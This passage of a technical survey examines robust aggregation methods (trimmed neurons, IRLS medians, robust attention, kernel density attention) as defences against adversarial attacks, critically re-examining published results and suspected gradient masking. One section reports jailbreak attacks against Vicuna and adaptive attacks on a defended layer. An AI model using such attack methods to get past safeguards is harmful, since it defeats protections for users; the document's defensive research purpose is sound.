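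This bound is loose too. With 784 inputs, $k=10$, 60,000 training examples and $c=1$, the middle term is 1.12, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 8 million examples. The bound is still useful because it proves that the gap closes as the training set grows, which is not obvious when the attack may change any $k$ inputs by any amount.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

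Beliaev and colleagues trained a five-layer fully connected network on MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits. Each first-layer neuron has 784 inputs and drops its ten largest and ten smallest products. The later layers use ordinary sums, since the first layer is meant to stop the attack before it spreads. For CIFAR-10, they applied truncation before the first convolution of VGG-19, a standard image network, an extension they describe as heuristic.

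The attack was Sparse-RS, a random search that needs no gradients. It changes a set of pixels, repeatedly swaps some of them at random, and keeps a swap if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. Each trial uses one query to the network. Both the trimmed and the untrimmed networks went through adversarial training against Sparse-RS with 10 pixels and 300 queries. The table gives accuracy in percent.

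| Network | Clean | Changed pixels | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untrimmed | 98.0 | 3, 5 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, trimmed | 98.7 | 3 | 95.5 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| | | 5 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| | | 8 | 85.9 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10, untrimmed | 87.7 | 3 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| | | 8 | 52.9 | 40.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed | 87.3 | 3 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 67.8 |
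| | | 8 | 70.7 | 61.3 | 53.1 |

Trimming barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training reduced it more, since the MNIST network scored 99.3% and the CIFAR-10 network about 91% without adversarial training. But without it, the trimmed MNIST network lost all its robust accuracy once the attacker could change 13 or more pixels, even when the layer trimmed one product from each end for every pixel the attacker could change.

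The zeros in the first row look worse than they should because the attack could set a pixel to as much as 100 times its normal range. No valid image contains such a value, and one is enough to ruin an ordinary sum. Beliaev and colleagues also ran the Pointwise Attack, which searches for the smallest number of changed pixels that alters the prediction, with and without the wider range. The figures are the median number of pixels it needed to change.

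| Network | Valid pixel values | Up to 100 times the range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untrimmed | 13 | 1 |
| MNIST, trimmed | 21 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, untrimmed | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed | 17 | 11 |

On valid MNIST images, trimming raised the number from 13 to 21, a gain much smaller than the difference between 0% and 58.8%. Randomized ablation, a defence that takes a majority vote over thousands of copies of the image with most pixels removed, reached 31 in its own published test. On valid CIFAR-10 images, the gain from trimming remained large.

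Sparse-RS was still finding new mistakes when it stopped. At 8 changed pixels, the trimmed MNIST network lost 12.7 points of accuracy between 300 and 1,000 queries and another 14.4 between 1,000 and 5,000. The 58.8% is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy, which may be much lower. But on CIFAR-10, the advantage of trimming grew from 18 points at 300 queries to 27 at 5,000, so a longer search alone seems unlikely to eliminate that advantage.

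The trimmed networks were trained on Sparse-RS and tested against Sparse-RS and the Pointwise Attack, neither of which uses gradients, so a gradient-based attack might fool them more often. The current standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, runs Sparse-RS and two gradient-based attacks for up to 10,000 iterations each, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). Sparse-RS is slow where gradients would help it choose pixels. On one ImageNet model with 50 changed pixels, it left 40.3% of the images correctly classified, while a gradient attack left 30.5%. A network can also look much stronger against the attack it was trained on. The paper tested two networks adversarially trained with a gradient attack, and that attack left 75 to 84% of the images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left only 35 to 61%.

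### The neuron as a median

Hou and colleagues start from a network that already works. Their method, nonlinear robust pattern matching, treats the output $z$ of a neuron with $D$ inputs and weights $a_d$ as the solution of a least-squares problem,

$$\min_z\sum_{d=1}^D\Big(\frac zD-a_dx_d\Big)^2,$$

whose answer is the ordinary sum. Replacing the square with an absolute value gives

$$\min_z\sum_{d=1}^D\Big|\frac zD-a_dx_d\Big|,$$

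and now $z$ is $D$ times the median of the products. IRLS approximates this answer. It starts from the ordinary sum and repeats

$$z\leftarrow D\,\frac{\sum_d w_d\,a_dx_d}{\sum_d w_d},\qquad w_d=\frac1{|a_dx_d-z/D|}.$$

The code adds 0.001 to each distance. The ordinary sum of the seven products, including the 50, is 56. Successive rounds give 16.3, 8.7 and 7.9, approaching 7.0.

Hou and colleagues prove that an outlier has limited influence on the result after one round. Their proof holds the starting sum fixed, but the outlier changes that sum too. If we account for this, the output after one round still grows without limit as the outlier grows, at about a fifth of the rate of the ordinary sum with seven inputs and about 1/780 of the rate with 784. In wide layers the difference from a true median hardly matters, but a small convolution window needs more rounds.

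The final output is a blend,

$$\lambda\,z_{\rm sum}+(1-\lambda)\,z_{\rm robust},$$

so $\lambda=1$ is the ordinary neuron and $\lambda=0$ is full replacement. Any $\lambda$ above zero gives up the breakdown point, because the ordinary sum inside the blend can still go anywhere. At $\lambda=0.9$ after one round, the seven products with the 50 give 52.0, which is barely better than 56. The blend is nonetheless necessary, as the first experiment made clear.

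### What full replacement does to accuracy

Hou and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST in the ordinary way, then varied $\lambda$ without changing any weights. They used the same $\lambda$ in all layers and apparently a single round of IRLS, since the figures match those in their later comparison. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a small-change attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each column heading gives the largest change allowed. The networks in the last three rows had some kind of adversarial training. Accuracy is in percent.

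| Network | Clean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ (ordinary sum) | 90.8 | 31.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\lambda=0.9$ | 90.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| $\lambda=0.7$ | 89.7 | 73.7 | 43.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 84.1 | 74.4 | 50.0 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| $\lambda=0.3$ | 69.5 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 23.1 | 15.5 |
| $\lambda=0$ (full replacement) | 18.8 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
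| Ordinary sum, adversarial training | 76.4 | 66.0 | 57.6 | 35.0 | 9.1 |
| Blend, only $\lambda$ tuned | 81.5 | 75.3 | 61.2 | 33.7 | 20.1 |
| Blend, everything tuned | 86.1 | 81.7 | 75.8 | 58.7 | 39.8 |

Full replacement cuts clean accuracy from 90.8% to 18.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. MNIST shows why, since most pixels of a digit are background. If the background has the value 0, as is usual, more than half the products in a first-layer neuron are exactly 0. Their median is then 0 whatever the digit, and the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 are ignored as outliers.

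Clean accuracy falls more in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues used a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, at one eighth of its normal width. Its clean accuracy fell from 67.9% at $\lambda=1$ to 59.2% at 0.9, 40.8% at 0.8 and 16.0% at 0.5. At 0.4 it was 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. They suggest that the error in each layer's estimate builds up across layers.

### Tuning the blend

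Tuning recovers most of the loss. The version that needs less computation keeps the trained weights and uses adversarial training to adjust only one $\lambda$ per layer. The full version also adjusts the weights, over five passes through the data. On the narrow ResNet-18, tuning only $\lambda$ gave 69.1% clean accuracy and tuning everything gave 71.8%, both above the ordinary network's 67.9%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks an image by repeating small gradient steps within a budget. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the ordinary network scored 41.5%, the version with only $\lambda$ tuned 44.1% and the fully tuned version 50.9%. At 32/255 they scored 3.2%, 12.6% and 30.0%.

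In the fully tuned MNIST network, $\lambda$ was 0.925 in the first layer, 0.119 in the second and 0.325 in the third, so the first layer computes almost an ordinary sum. This fits the first section's argument that robust aggregation can't stop a small-change attack at the input but might help deeper in the network. When Hou and colleagues tuned only $\lambda$, at seven attack strengths, the first layer always had the highest $\lambda$ and the second always had the lowest. Stronger attacks in training mostly lowered all three. Against sparse attacks, Beliaev and colleagues instead put all the robustness in the first layer, where the few bad inputs arrive.

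Hou and colleagues tested attacks that were limited in the number of changed pixels, the total squared change, or the change per pixel. The gain over the ordinary network was smaller under the per-pixel limit than under either of the others, as the same argument would predict.

Their MNIST baselines are weak. The ordinary network scored 90.8% on clean digits, slightly below the 91.1% of their single-layer network, whereas the larger network of Beliaev and colleagues scored 99.3% before adversarial training. Improvements on such a baseline may not carry over to a more accurate classifier.

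### Are the gains real?

The row for $\lambda=0.9$ is hard to believe. Nine tenths of each neuron's output is still the ordinary sum, so the neuron passes on nine tenths of any change an attack makes to that sum. Yet under an attack of size 0.1, accuracy rises from 2.6% to 17.9%. With four rounds of IRLS instead of one, it reaches 61.1%, while clean accuracy stays at 90.6%. More rounds bring the robust term closer to the median, which on clean digits is close to zero if the background is 0. The network is then nearly the ordinary one with its sums scaled by 0.9, so inputs that fool the ordinary network should usually fool this one too.

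A likelier explanation is that the robust term disturbs the gradient that FGSM follows. A product equal to the current estimate gets a weight of 1,000 and one that is 0.1 away gets a weight of about 10, so tiny changes in the input can sharply change the weights and their gradients. This would be gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients less useful to the attack without removing the harmful inputs. Computing the attack on the ordinary network and applying the altered images to the blended one would test this directly.

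A similar warning appeared on the full-width ResNet-18. The table gives the CIFAR-10 figures from the published version of the paper, next to four of the eight defences it compares, all of which keep ordinary sums. C&W is a gradient attack with a different objective from PGD's.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 80.9 | 58.4 | 44.4 | 46.7 | 42.1 |
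| MART | 79.0 | 60.9 | 48.9 | 45.9 | 43.9 |
| AWP | 81.2 | 55.3 | 51.6 | 48.0 | 46.9 |
| DYNAT | 82.3 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 45.1 |
| Robust blend, everything tuned | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.2 | 64.1 | 52.6 |

In their October 2024 preprint, Hou and colleagues reported that the robust blend scored 64.6% under AutoAttack and 57.2% under PGD. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so it should be the stronger test, and it was for every other defence in the table. A network that does better against the stronger attack usually has gradients that mislead the attack. The same reversal appeared on narrow ResNets, where the robust layers scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in seven of nine settings and the ordinary layers never did.

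The published version replaces the 64.6% with 52.6%, which removes the reversal, and leaves out the two tables for narrow ResNets. It does not explain the change. With the new figure, the robust blend leads the next best defence by 5.7 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower than that defence's. The lead is respectable, but much smaller than the 17.7 points in the preprint.

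Some of the published figures are odd. The robust blend scores 6.8 points higher under C&W than under PGD, and none of the other eight defences has a gap above 3.9. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, lowers all the defences well below their AutoAttack scores, so it probably ran with a looser budget. The robust blend still had the highest score under DeepFool, at 36.5%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a small network with robust layers scored 15.1% under PGD at 2/255 and 12.5% at 8/255, whereas the ordinary network fell from 13.1% to 3.9%. PGD may have been stuck on the robust network, since quadrupling the budget lowered the score by only 2.6 points.

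One result in the paper's favour does not depend on gradients. Hou and colleagues applied randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the vote to calculate a radius within which the prediction cannot change. The network with robust layers did better than the ordinary one at several noise levels. This is evidence that it is more stable under random noise, which is a milder test than an attack on the network itself.

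They also compared the hidden values for clean and attacked digits in LeNet, a small convolutional network. In the last layer, the attack changed the values by 18.95 in the ordinary network and 0.79 in the robust one, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. But each network was attacked using its own gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether the robust layer reduces the effect of an attack or makes an effective attack harder to find.

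No one seems to have independently re-tested the method. A convincing test would include direct attacks on the IRLS layer, for example with smoothed weights in the backward pass, as well as adversarial images made against the ordinary network.

### Learned aggregation

Bozyigit makes the aggregation rule trainable. One rule, F-Mean, is a weighted mean of the products $z_i$ with weights proportional to $\big(\ln(1+e^{z_i})\big)^p$, where $p$ is learned. Another, Gaussian Support, gives each product a weight that grows with the number of other products close to it, where the learned width $\sigma$ sets the scale for closeness. Both are blended with the ordinary sum in learned proportions, and they appear in only one layer near the end of each network.

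Training settled on values of $p$ between 0.43 and 0.50, which Bozyigit interprets as a preference for suppressing extreme activations. This is true only relative to the starting value of 1. The plain mean corresponds to $p=0$, and any positive $p$ gives large products more weight than the mean does, so F-Mean amplifies positive outliers and suppresses negative ones. On the seven numbers with $p=0.45$, the 50 gets 46 percent of the weight and the result is 23.6, much worse than the mean of 8.0. If the outlier is −50 instead, its weight is practically zero and the result is 1.0.

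Gaussian Support does better, giving 2.32 with the learned widths. The outlier of 50 keeps a weight of 1/37 because every product counts as its own neighbour. One IRLS round from the mean gives almost the same estimate. The Gaussian Support estimate also grows without limit as the outlier grows.

The measured gains are small. On CIFAR-10, F-Mean raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 77.7% to 78.4% with random noise added at test time, and from 87.3% to 87.6% on clean images. In a small fully connected network, the blend of all three rules gained 3.3 points with noise and 2.9 points without, so most of the improvement comes from a better classifier rather than resistance to noise. Bozyigit did not test adversarial attacks and leaves comparison with trimmed means and M-estimators to future work.

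## Can attention use a robust mean?

An attention layer already computes a mean, so a robust estimator fits into it more naturally than into a neuron. For one query, the output is $z=\sum_j a_jv_j$, the mean of the value vectors $v_j$ under the attention weights $a_j$. The same output solves a weighted least-squares problem,

$$\min_z\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2,$$

because the derivative, $2\sum_j a_j(z-v_j)$, is zero only at the weighted mean. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, replace the squared distance with a penalty $\rho$:

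$$\min_z\sum_j a_j\,\rho(\lVert v_j-z\rVert).$$

The softmax still sets the weights $a_j$, and only the way of combining the values changes. The method therefore adds no learned parameters, and it can go into a trained model without further training. (Hou is also the first author of the robust neuron in the previous section.)

### The reweighting step

To solve the new problem, write the penalty as a function of the squared distance, $\phi(s)=\rho(\sqrt s)$. For every penalty that Hou and colleagues use, $\phi$ is concave, so it never rises above its tangent lines. If the current estimate is $z^{(k)}$ and $d_j$ is its distance from $v_j$, the tangent at $d_j^2$ gives

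$$\rho(\lVert v_j-z\rVert)\le w_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2+\text{constant},\qquad w_j=\frac{\rho'(d_j)}{2d_j}.$$

Multiplying by $a_j$ and adding up over the tokens gives a quadratic function of $z$, whose minimum is another weighted mean:

$$z^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j}.$$

The quadratic equals the total penalty at $z^{(k)}$ and is never below it elsewhere, so each step never raises the total penalty. This is IRLS with the attention weights as an extra factor. Hou and colleagues call it Newton-IRLS because one Newton step minimizes a quadratic exactly, but the update is the usual IRLS update.

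Their main choice is the minimax concave penalty, which gives the weight $\max(1/d_j-1/\gamma,\,0)$ up to a constant factor. A token whose value lies further than $\gamma$ from the estimate gets no weight. The layer starts from the ordinary attention output and repeats four lines of code, three times by default:

1. Compute the distance from the current output to every value vector.
2. Turn each distance into a weight with the formula above.
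3. Multiply by the attention weights and rescale so that the results add up to 1.
4. Replace the output with the new weighted mean.

Suppose four tokens have attention weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 and value vectors (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). The ordinary output is the origin. If an attacker changes the last vector to (0,−10), the ordinary output moves to (0,−1.8). The four vectors are then 2.06, 2.06, 2.8 and 8.2 away from the output. With $\gamma=4$, the last token gets no weight in the first round, and the output becomes (0,0.13). Two more rounds take it to (0,0.29) and (0,0.35). The output doesn't return to the origin because the attacker also removed (0,−1), which had balanced (0,1).

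A more extreme vector causes the problem that redescending penalties have with bad starting points. With (0,−100), the ordinary output is (0,−19.8), which is more than 4 from every value vector, so all four weights are zero. The PyTorch function that rescales the weights then returns zeros, and the next round starts from the origin. The origin happens to be a good starting point here, so the layer recovers. If the good vectors had all been more than 4 from the origin, the output would have stayed at zero.

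### Text classification

Hou and colleagues tested the layer in BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted into four topics. TextFooler, the main attack, finds the words that matter most to the prediction and swaps them for synonyms until the prediction changes. PWWS also swaps in synonyms, DeepWordBug changes individual characters, and TextBugger does both. Adversarial training added 1,000 texts per epoch, altered by the same attack used in the test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

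| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| Absolute penalty | 94.2 | 23.8 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| Huber penalty | 94.2 | 24.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Minimax concave penalty | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| Minimax concave, adversarial training | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

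The minimax concave penalty doubles accuracy under TextFooler without any training, and it adds 14.7 points on top of adversarial training. The absolute and Huber penalties, which never fully discard a token, gain less than 5 points under TextFooler. The 39.2% accuracy under TextFooler comes from five rounds of reweighting, which had a clean accuracy of 93.6% in a separate comparison. The 93.2% clean accuracy in the table comes from three rounds, which scored 37.8% under TextFooler. The actual drop in clean accuracy with five rounds is therefore about half a point.

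A similar mismatch obscures a much larger loss of clean accuracy on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Hou and colleagues report that the robust layer raises accuracy under TextFooler from 7.9% to 28.2% and clean accuracy from 62.5% to 63.3%. Their results for individual thresholds show that the 63.3% comes from $\gamma=0.2$, where accuracy under attack was only 9.4%, while the 28.2% comes from $\gamma=0.4$, where clean accuracy was 56.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

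All four attacks search by querying the target model. TextFooler used an average of 335 queries per text on BERT and 377 on the robust version. The attacks therefore adjust their word choices to the robust layer, but they were not designed specifically for it, so they are not adaptive attacks.

It is also unclear whether the gain comes from rejecting a minority of bad tokens. Hou and colleagues limited the share of words that TextFooler could change in the input to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The robust layer raised accuracy from 64.7% to 67.6% at a 10% limit and from 25.7% to 48.9% at a 40% limit. A robust mean should help most when few inputs are bad, yet the gain was eight times larger at the higher limit. Accuracy with the robust layer barely fell between the 30% and 40% limits, possibly because TextFooler's word-by-word search got stuck.

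The altered tokens are not extreme outliers either. In BERT's attention layers, the squared distance between an altered token's value and the clean output averaged 6.2 to 8.1, depending on the layer, so a typical distance was about 2.5 to 2.8. With $\gamma=4$, the penalty probably reduces the weight of most altered tokens rather than removing them.

### Images

Hou and colleagues put the same layer into a vision transformer (ViT) trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD, using seven steps of 2/255 each. In their main results, the robust model reaches 98.4% clean accuracy and 77.4%, 48.1% and 33.4% under budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but their more detailed results show that each of these four figures comes from a different setting. All the robust models in the table use the minimax concave penalty.

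| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 98.7 | 34.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| $\gamma=2$, 3 rounds | 98.4 | 56.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| $\gamma=4$, 3 rounds | 95.8 | 65.2 | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| $\gamma=4$, 6 rounds | 92.6 | 77.4 | 43.3 | 28.9 |
| $\gamma=4$, 8 rounds | 91.4 | 76.2 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| $\gamma=4$, 9 rounds | 90.8 | 75.6 | 48.1 | 33.2 |

The setting that raises accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0.3% to 33.4% also lowers clean accuracy to 91.4%, so the error rate on unaltered images rises from 1.3% to 8.6%. The setting that keeps 98.4% clean accuracy reaches 3.0% under the same attack. Hou and colleagues describe the method as converging within three rounds, but three are far from enough here, and each round adds to the running time.

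Even 33.4% is surprising, because a small-change attack leaves the first attention layer without a clean majority of tokens. Some of the results suggest gradient masking. At 1/255 with six rounds, the model scored 76.0% under the single-step attack FGSM and 77.4% under PGD, which should be the stronger attack. The ordinary ViT scored 60.4% under FGSM and 34.6% under PGD. The model also scored higher under PGD than under FGSM with four and five rounds. PGD's step was twice the budget at 1/255, which makes it a crude search, but it still lowered the ordinary ViT's score by 26 points more than FGSM did. At the larger budgets, PGD was the stronger attack on both models.

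Hou and colleagues did not report an image attack designed to defeat the layer, or one with many more steps. The image gains are therefore less certain than the text gains, because the text attacks don't depend mainly on gradients.

### Large language models

The minimax concave penalty worked less well in larger models. For T5, with 770 million parameters, Hou and colleagues altered the instruction that asks the model to judge whether a film review is positive. After five altered words, the ordinary model scored 63.4% and the robust model 64.4%. After twelve, the ordinary model scored 29.7% and the robust model 61.4%. In LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, the absolute and minimax concave penalties reduced accuracy too much. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the penalties not being quadratic near zero, so that they change the output even when no token is an outlier.

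For large models they recommend Huber's penalty or a new combination that is quadratic up to a threshold $\delta$, then levels off and is flat beyond $\gamma$. Both give the ordinary mean when all values lie within $\delta$ of it.

They also tested Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, against jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model comply with harmful requests. Jailbreaks prepared on the ordinary model succeeded 91.8% of the time against that model, 1.8% of the time against the version with Huber's penalty and $\delta=0.1$, and 70.0% of the time with $\delta=1$.

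The attacker had never used the robust model, so those jailbreaks were not adaptive. When the attack ran on the robust model, with gradients passing through the new layer, the success rate at the largest attack budget was 78.6% at best, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary model. Hou and colleagues call this attack adaptive. It has full access to the defended model, but it is a general-purpose attack that nobody redesigned for this layer. They ran it for thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 but not 0.1, the setting that produced the 1.8%.

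They did not measure how well the robust Vicuna answers ordinary questions, so the loss of usefulness is unknown. They counted a jailbreak as a failure when the reply contained a stock refusal phrase, so a model that refused every request would have a jailbreak success rate of zero. With $\delta=0.1$, Huber's penalty is close to the absolute penalty, which badly damaged accuracy in LLaMA.

### Robust density estimates

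An earlier method applies robust statistics to the attention weights instead of the final average. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, start from a classical regression formula, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. To predict the value at a query $q$, it averages the known values $v_j$ with weights that fall with the distance between $q$ and the keys $k_j$:

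$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,K(q-k_j)}{\sum_j K(q-k_j)}.$$

Here $K$ is a Gaussian bump. If all the keys have the same length, this is exactly softmax attention. The denominator is, up to a constant, a kernel density estimate, which places a bump on every key and averages them to estimate how densely the keys lie around $q$. That average of bumps again solves a least-squares problem, this time over functions, and Han and colleagues replace its squared penalty with Huber's or a redescending one. The result is a weight $\omega_j$ for each bump, which is low if the bump lies far from the others. They compute one set of weights from the keys for the denominator and another from the keys and values together for the numerator:

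$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,\omega_j^{\rm joint}K(q-k_j)}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\rm marginal}K(q-k_j)}.$$

In practice, the method runs one round of IRLS. A variant scales the density up and projects it back onto the set of weighted averages of kernels by solving an optimisation problem for the weights.

With Huber's penalty, this approach does not bound the influence of a value vector. All Gaussian bumps have the same size, so the distance between one bump and the average of the others has a fixed maximum. The weight of an isolated token therefore has a positive lower bound, but an attacker can make its value $v_j$ in the numerator arbitrarily large. ProTransformer avoids this problem because it sets the weight by the distance to the value itself.

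The median-of-means version draws random subsets of the tokens and computes the average of $K(q-k_j)$ in each. It then applies ordinary attention to the subset with the median average. In the language experiments, each subset was 80% as long as the sequence, and subsets could overlap. Each token is therefore likely to be in more than half of the subsets, so the chosen subset will usually contain any particular bad token. The selection also doesn't depend on the values, so a token with a normal key and an extreme value can still be included.

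Han and colleagues trained language models with each mechanism on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. In the test with swapped words, an automated search replaced selected keywords with the token "AAA".

| Model | Clean perplexity | With swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 34.29 | 74.56 |
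| Huber weights | 32.29 | 55.68 |
| Scaled and projected density | 32.18 | 54.97 |
| Median-of-means | 34.68 | 52.14 |

The improvement under word swaps is large, but the swap always inserts the same meaningless token, which is easier to treat as an outlier than a well-chosen synonym. Gains on images were smaller. On ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, a small vision transformer scored 72.2% clean and 41.8% under PGD. The scaled and projected version scored 73.2% and 44.5%, and median-of-means scored 71.9% and 43.8%. The best competing design, which uses more parameters, scored 74.4% and 43.4%. Han and colleagues used standard attacks, none designed against their mechanism.

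### Softmax attention as a robust estimator

Distance-based attention is already a robust estimator in one sense. Take the keys as data points and use Welsch's penalty, whose IRLS weight is a Gaussian function of the distance. One round of IRLS that starts from the query $q$ gives

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2s^2}\,k_j}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2s^2}},$$

where $s$ is the threshold. The squared distance is $\lVert q\rVert^2+\lVert k_j\rVert^2-2q^\top k_j$. The first term is the same for every token and cancels. If all keys have the same length, the second cancels too, which leaves weights proportional to $e^{q^\top k_j/s^2}$. With $s^2=\sqrt{d_k}$, these are the standard softmax weights. Averaging the values $v_j$ in place of the keys then gives ordinary attention.

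On the seven numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, with $s=0.5$, a query of 1.0 returns 1.0 because the 50 has almost no weight. A query of 49 returns 50. In this reading, an outlier is a token far from the query, even if it agrees with most other tokens. Repeating the step moves the output to the cluster nearest the query.

Racioppo (2026), in *Robust Filter Attention*, builds a full attention layer on this idea. It treats each token as a noisy observation of a hidden state that drifts over time. The layer carries every past key forward to the current position and measures its distance $D$ from the query in units of the expected error, which depends on how long ago the token appeared. The weight is

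$$w=\Big(1+\frac{D^2}{\nu}\Big)^{-\kappa},$$

multiplied by the precision of the observation. For large $\nu$ it approaches Welsch's weight, and for small $\nu$ it falls off more slowly. Each layer performs one IRLS step from the estimate of the layer below, so a deep network repeats the step with changing data.

The experiments tested longer contexts rather than corrupted inputs. Small six-layer models were trained on 512-token contexts from WikiText-103, then tested on contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives their perplexity. RoPE and ALiBi are two common ways of encoding token positions, and damping sets how quickly a head reduces the weight of older tokens.

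| Model | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 202.36 |
| ALiBi | 28.59 | 26.30 |
| Robust Filter Attention, light damping | 27.54 | 37.19 |
| Light damping, Welsch-type weight | 27.98 | 33.51 |
| Robust Filter Attention, strong damping | 27.91 | 28.16 |

The layer is much more stable than RoPE beyond its training length, but most of that stability comes from the rule that treats older tokens as less certain. The slower-falling weight did slightly better than the Welsch-type weight at 512 tokens and worse at 4,096. No test contained a bad token, so the tests didn't measure whether the layer resists an attack.

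*The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* gives a similar derivation for directions instead of positions and reports no experiments. Racioppo points out that standard attention without normalised keys drops the term $-\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2$, which penalises long keys. An attacker could exploit this omission. For a query of (2,0), the dot product is 4 with a key of (2,0) and 20 with a key of (10,10). With $s=1$, the softmax gives the long, misaligned key about 9 million times as much weight. A distance-based score gives it practically none, because it lies 12.8 from the query. Many recent models normalise queries and keys, which removes this weakness.

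Another difficulty is that softmax weights must add up to 1. If no token matches the query, the least distant one can take nearly all the weight, however poor the match. Racioppo (2026), in *Dynamical Kernel Attention*, adds a constant to the denominator. If $S$ is the total evidence from the tokens, $\bar V$ their estimate and $V$ the current value, the layer moves by

$$\Delta V=\frac{S}{\gamma^{-2}+S}\,(\bar V-V),$$

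where $\gamma^2$ is now the variance of the current estimate. When $\gamma=1$ and the evidence is 0.01, the output moves about 1% of the way. The layer also caps the weight of each token before normalisation. But the cap limits only the weight, and a token with a well-matched key and an enormous value vector can still move the output as far as it likes.

That gap exists throughout this approach because attention compares keys but averages values. The layer checks whether a key fits the query but doesn't check the corresponding value. ProTransformer checks the values instead and uses the weights computed from the keys unchecked.

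*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) provides independent evidence that softmax attention is fairly robust. It tested small models that infer a task from examples in the prompt, some of them outliers. In the harder settings, transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax, lost accuracy sharply, while those with softmax attention did not. This fits the M-estimator interpretation, though the outliers in these tests were not tokens built to match the query.

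### Captured weight and copied tokens

ProTransformer's weak point is the attention weight, since bad tokens that hold more than half of it can control the estimate. A single token may not need a very high score to do this. If $n$ other tokens all have a score of 0, one token holds more than half the weight when its score exceeds $\ln n$. This threshold is 4.6 for 99 other tokens and 6.9 for 999, so making the sequence ten times as long raises it by only 2.3.

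Many useful attention heads give most of the weight to one token. To answer a question about a name that appears once in a long document, a model has to copy information from that place. The value it needs may be unlike all the others, in which case a robust layer treats it as an outlier.

Suppose the useful token has the value (5,0) and an attention weight of 0.4, and the others have values near the origin. Ordinary attention returns (2,0), which keeps much of the useful information. With the minimax concave penalty and $\gamma=4$, the first round gives about (0.9,0), and the second gives the origin. If the useful token has a weight of 0.6 instead, ordinary attention returns (3,0), the first round gives about (4.1,0), and the second gives (5,0). The layer no longer mixes values gradually, but drops the token if its weight is below half and returns its full value if its weight is above half.

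A head that rightly copies one unusual token can't be distinguished from a head dominated by an outlier using the weights and values alone, because an attacker's token with the same weight and value as a legitimate token would produce exactly the same outputs. Raising the robust mean's threshold preserves more of the copied information but also more of the attacker's influence.

It is still unclear how much a robust mean hurts attention in practice. Hou and colleagues measured clean accuracy on classification tasks, where many words point to the same answer and losing one does little harm. The WikiText-103 results of Han and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, since predicting the next word sometimes requires copying a rare name from earlier in the text, and the Huber version had a lower clean perplexity than the ordinary transformer. But their models were trained with the robust mechanism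 in place, so the heads could learn to work around it. Copying heads can't adapt this way when a robust layer is added to a finished model.

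## Does robust aggregation protect graph neural networks?

Robust aggregation suits graphs better than neurons, because the inputs to each average in a graph usually resemble one another. In the standard test, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the network predicts each paper's subject from its words and its neighbours. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, a tendency called homophily, so a neighbour unlike the rest is suspect. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 80% of the edges in Cora ML and 74% in Citeseer, the two graphs that most studies use, join papers on the same subject.

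The usual attack fits the theory too. The standard model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, gives node $v$ the weighted sum

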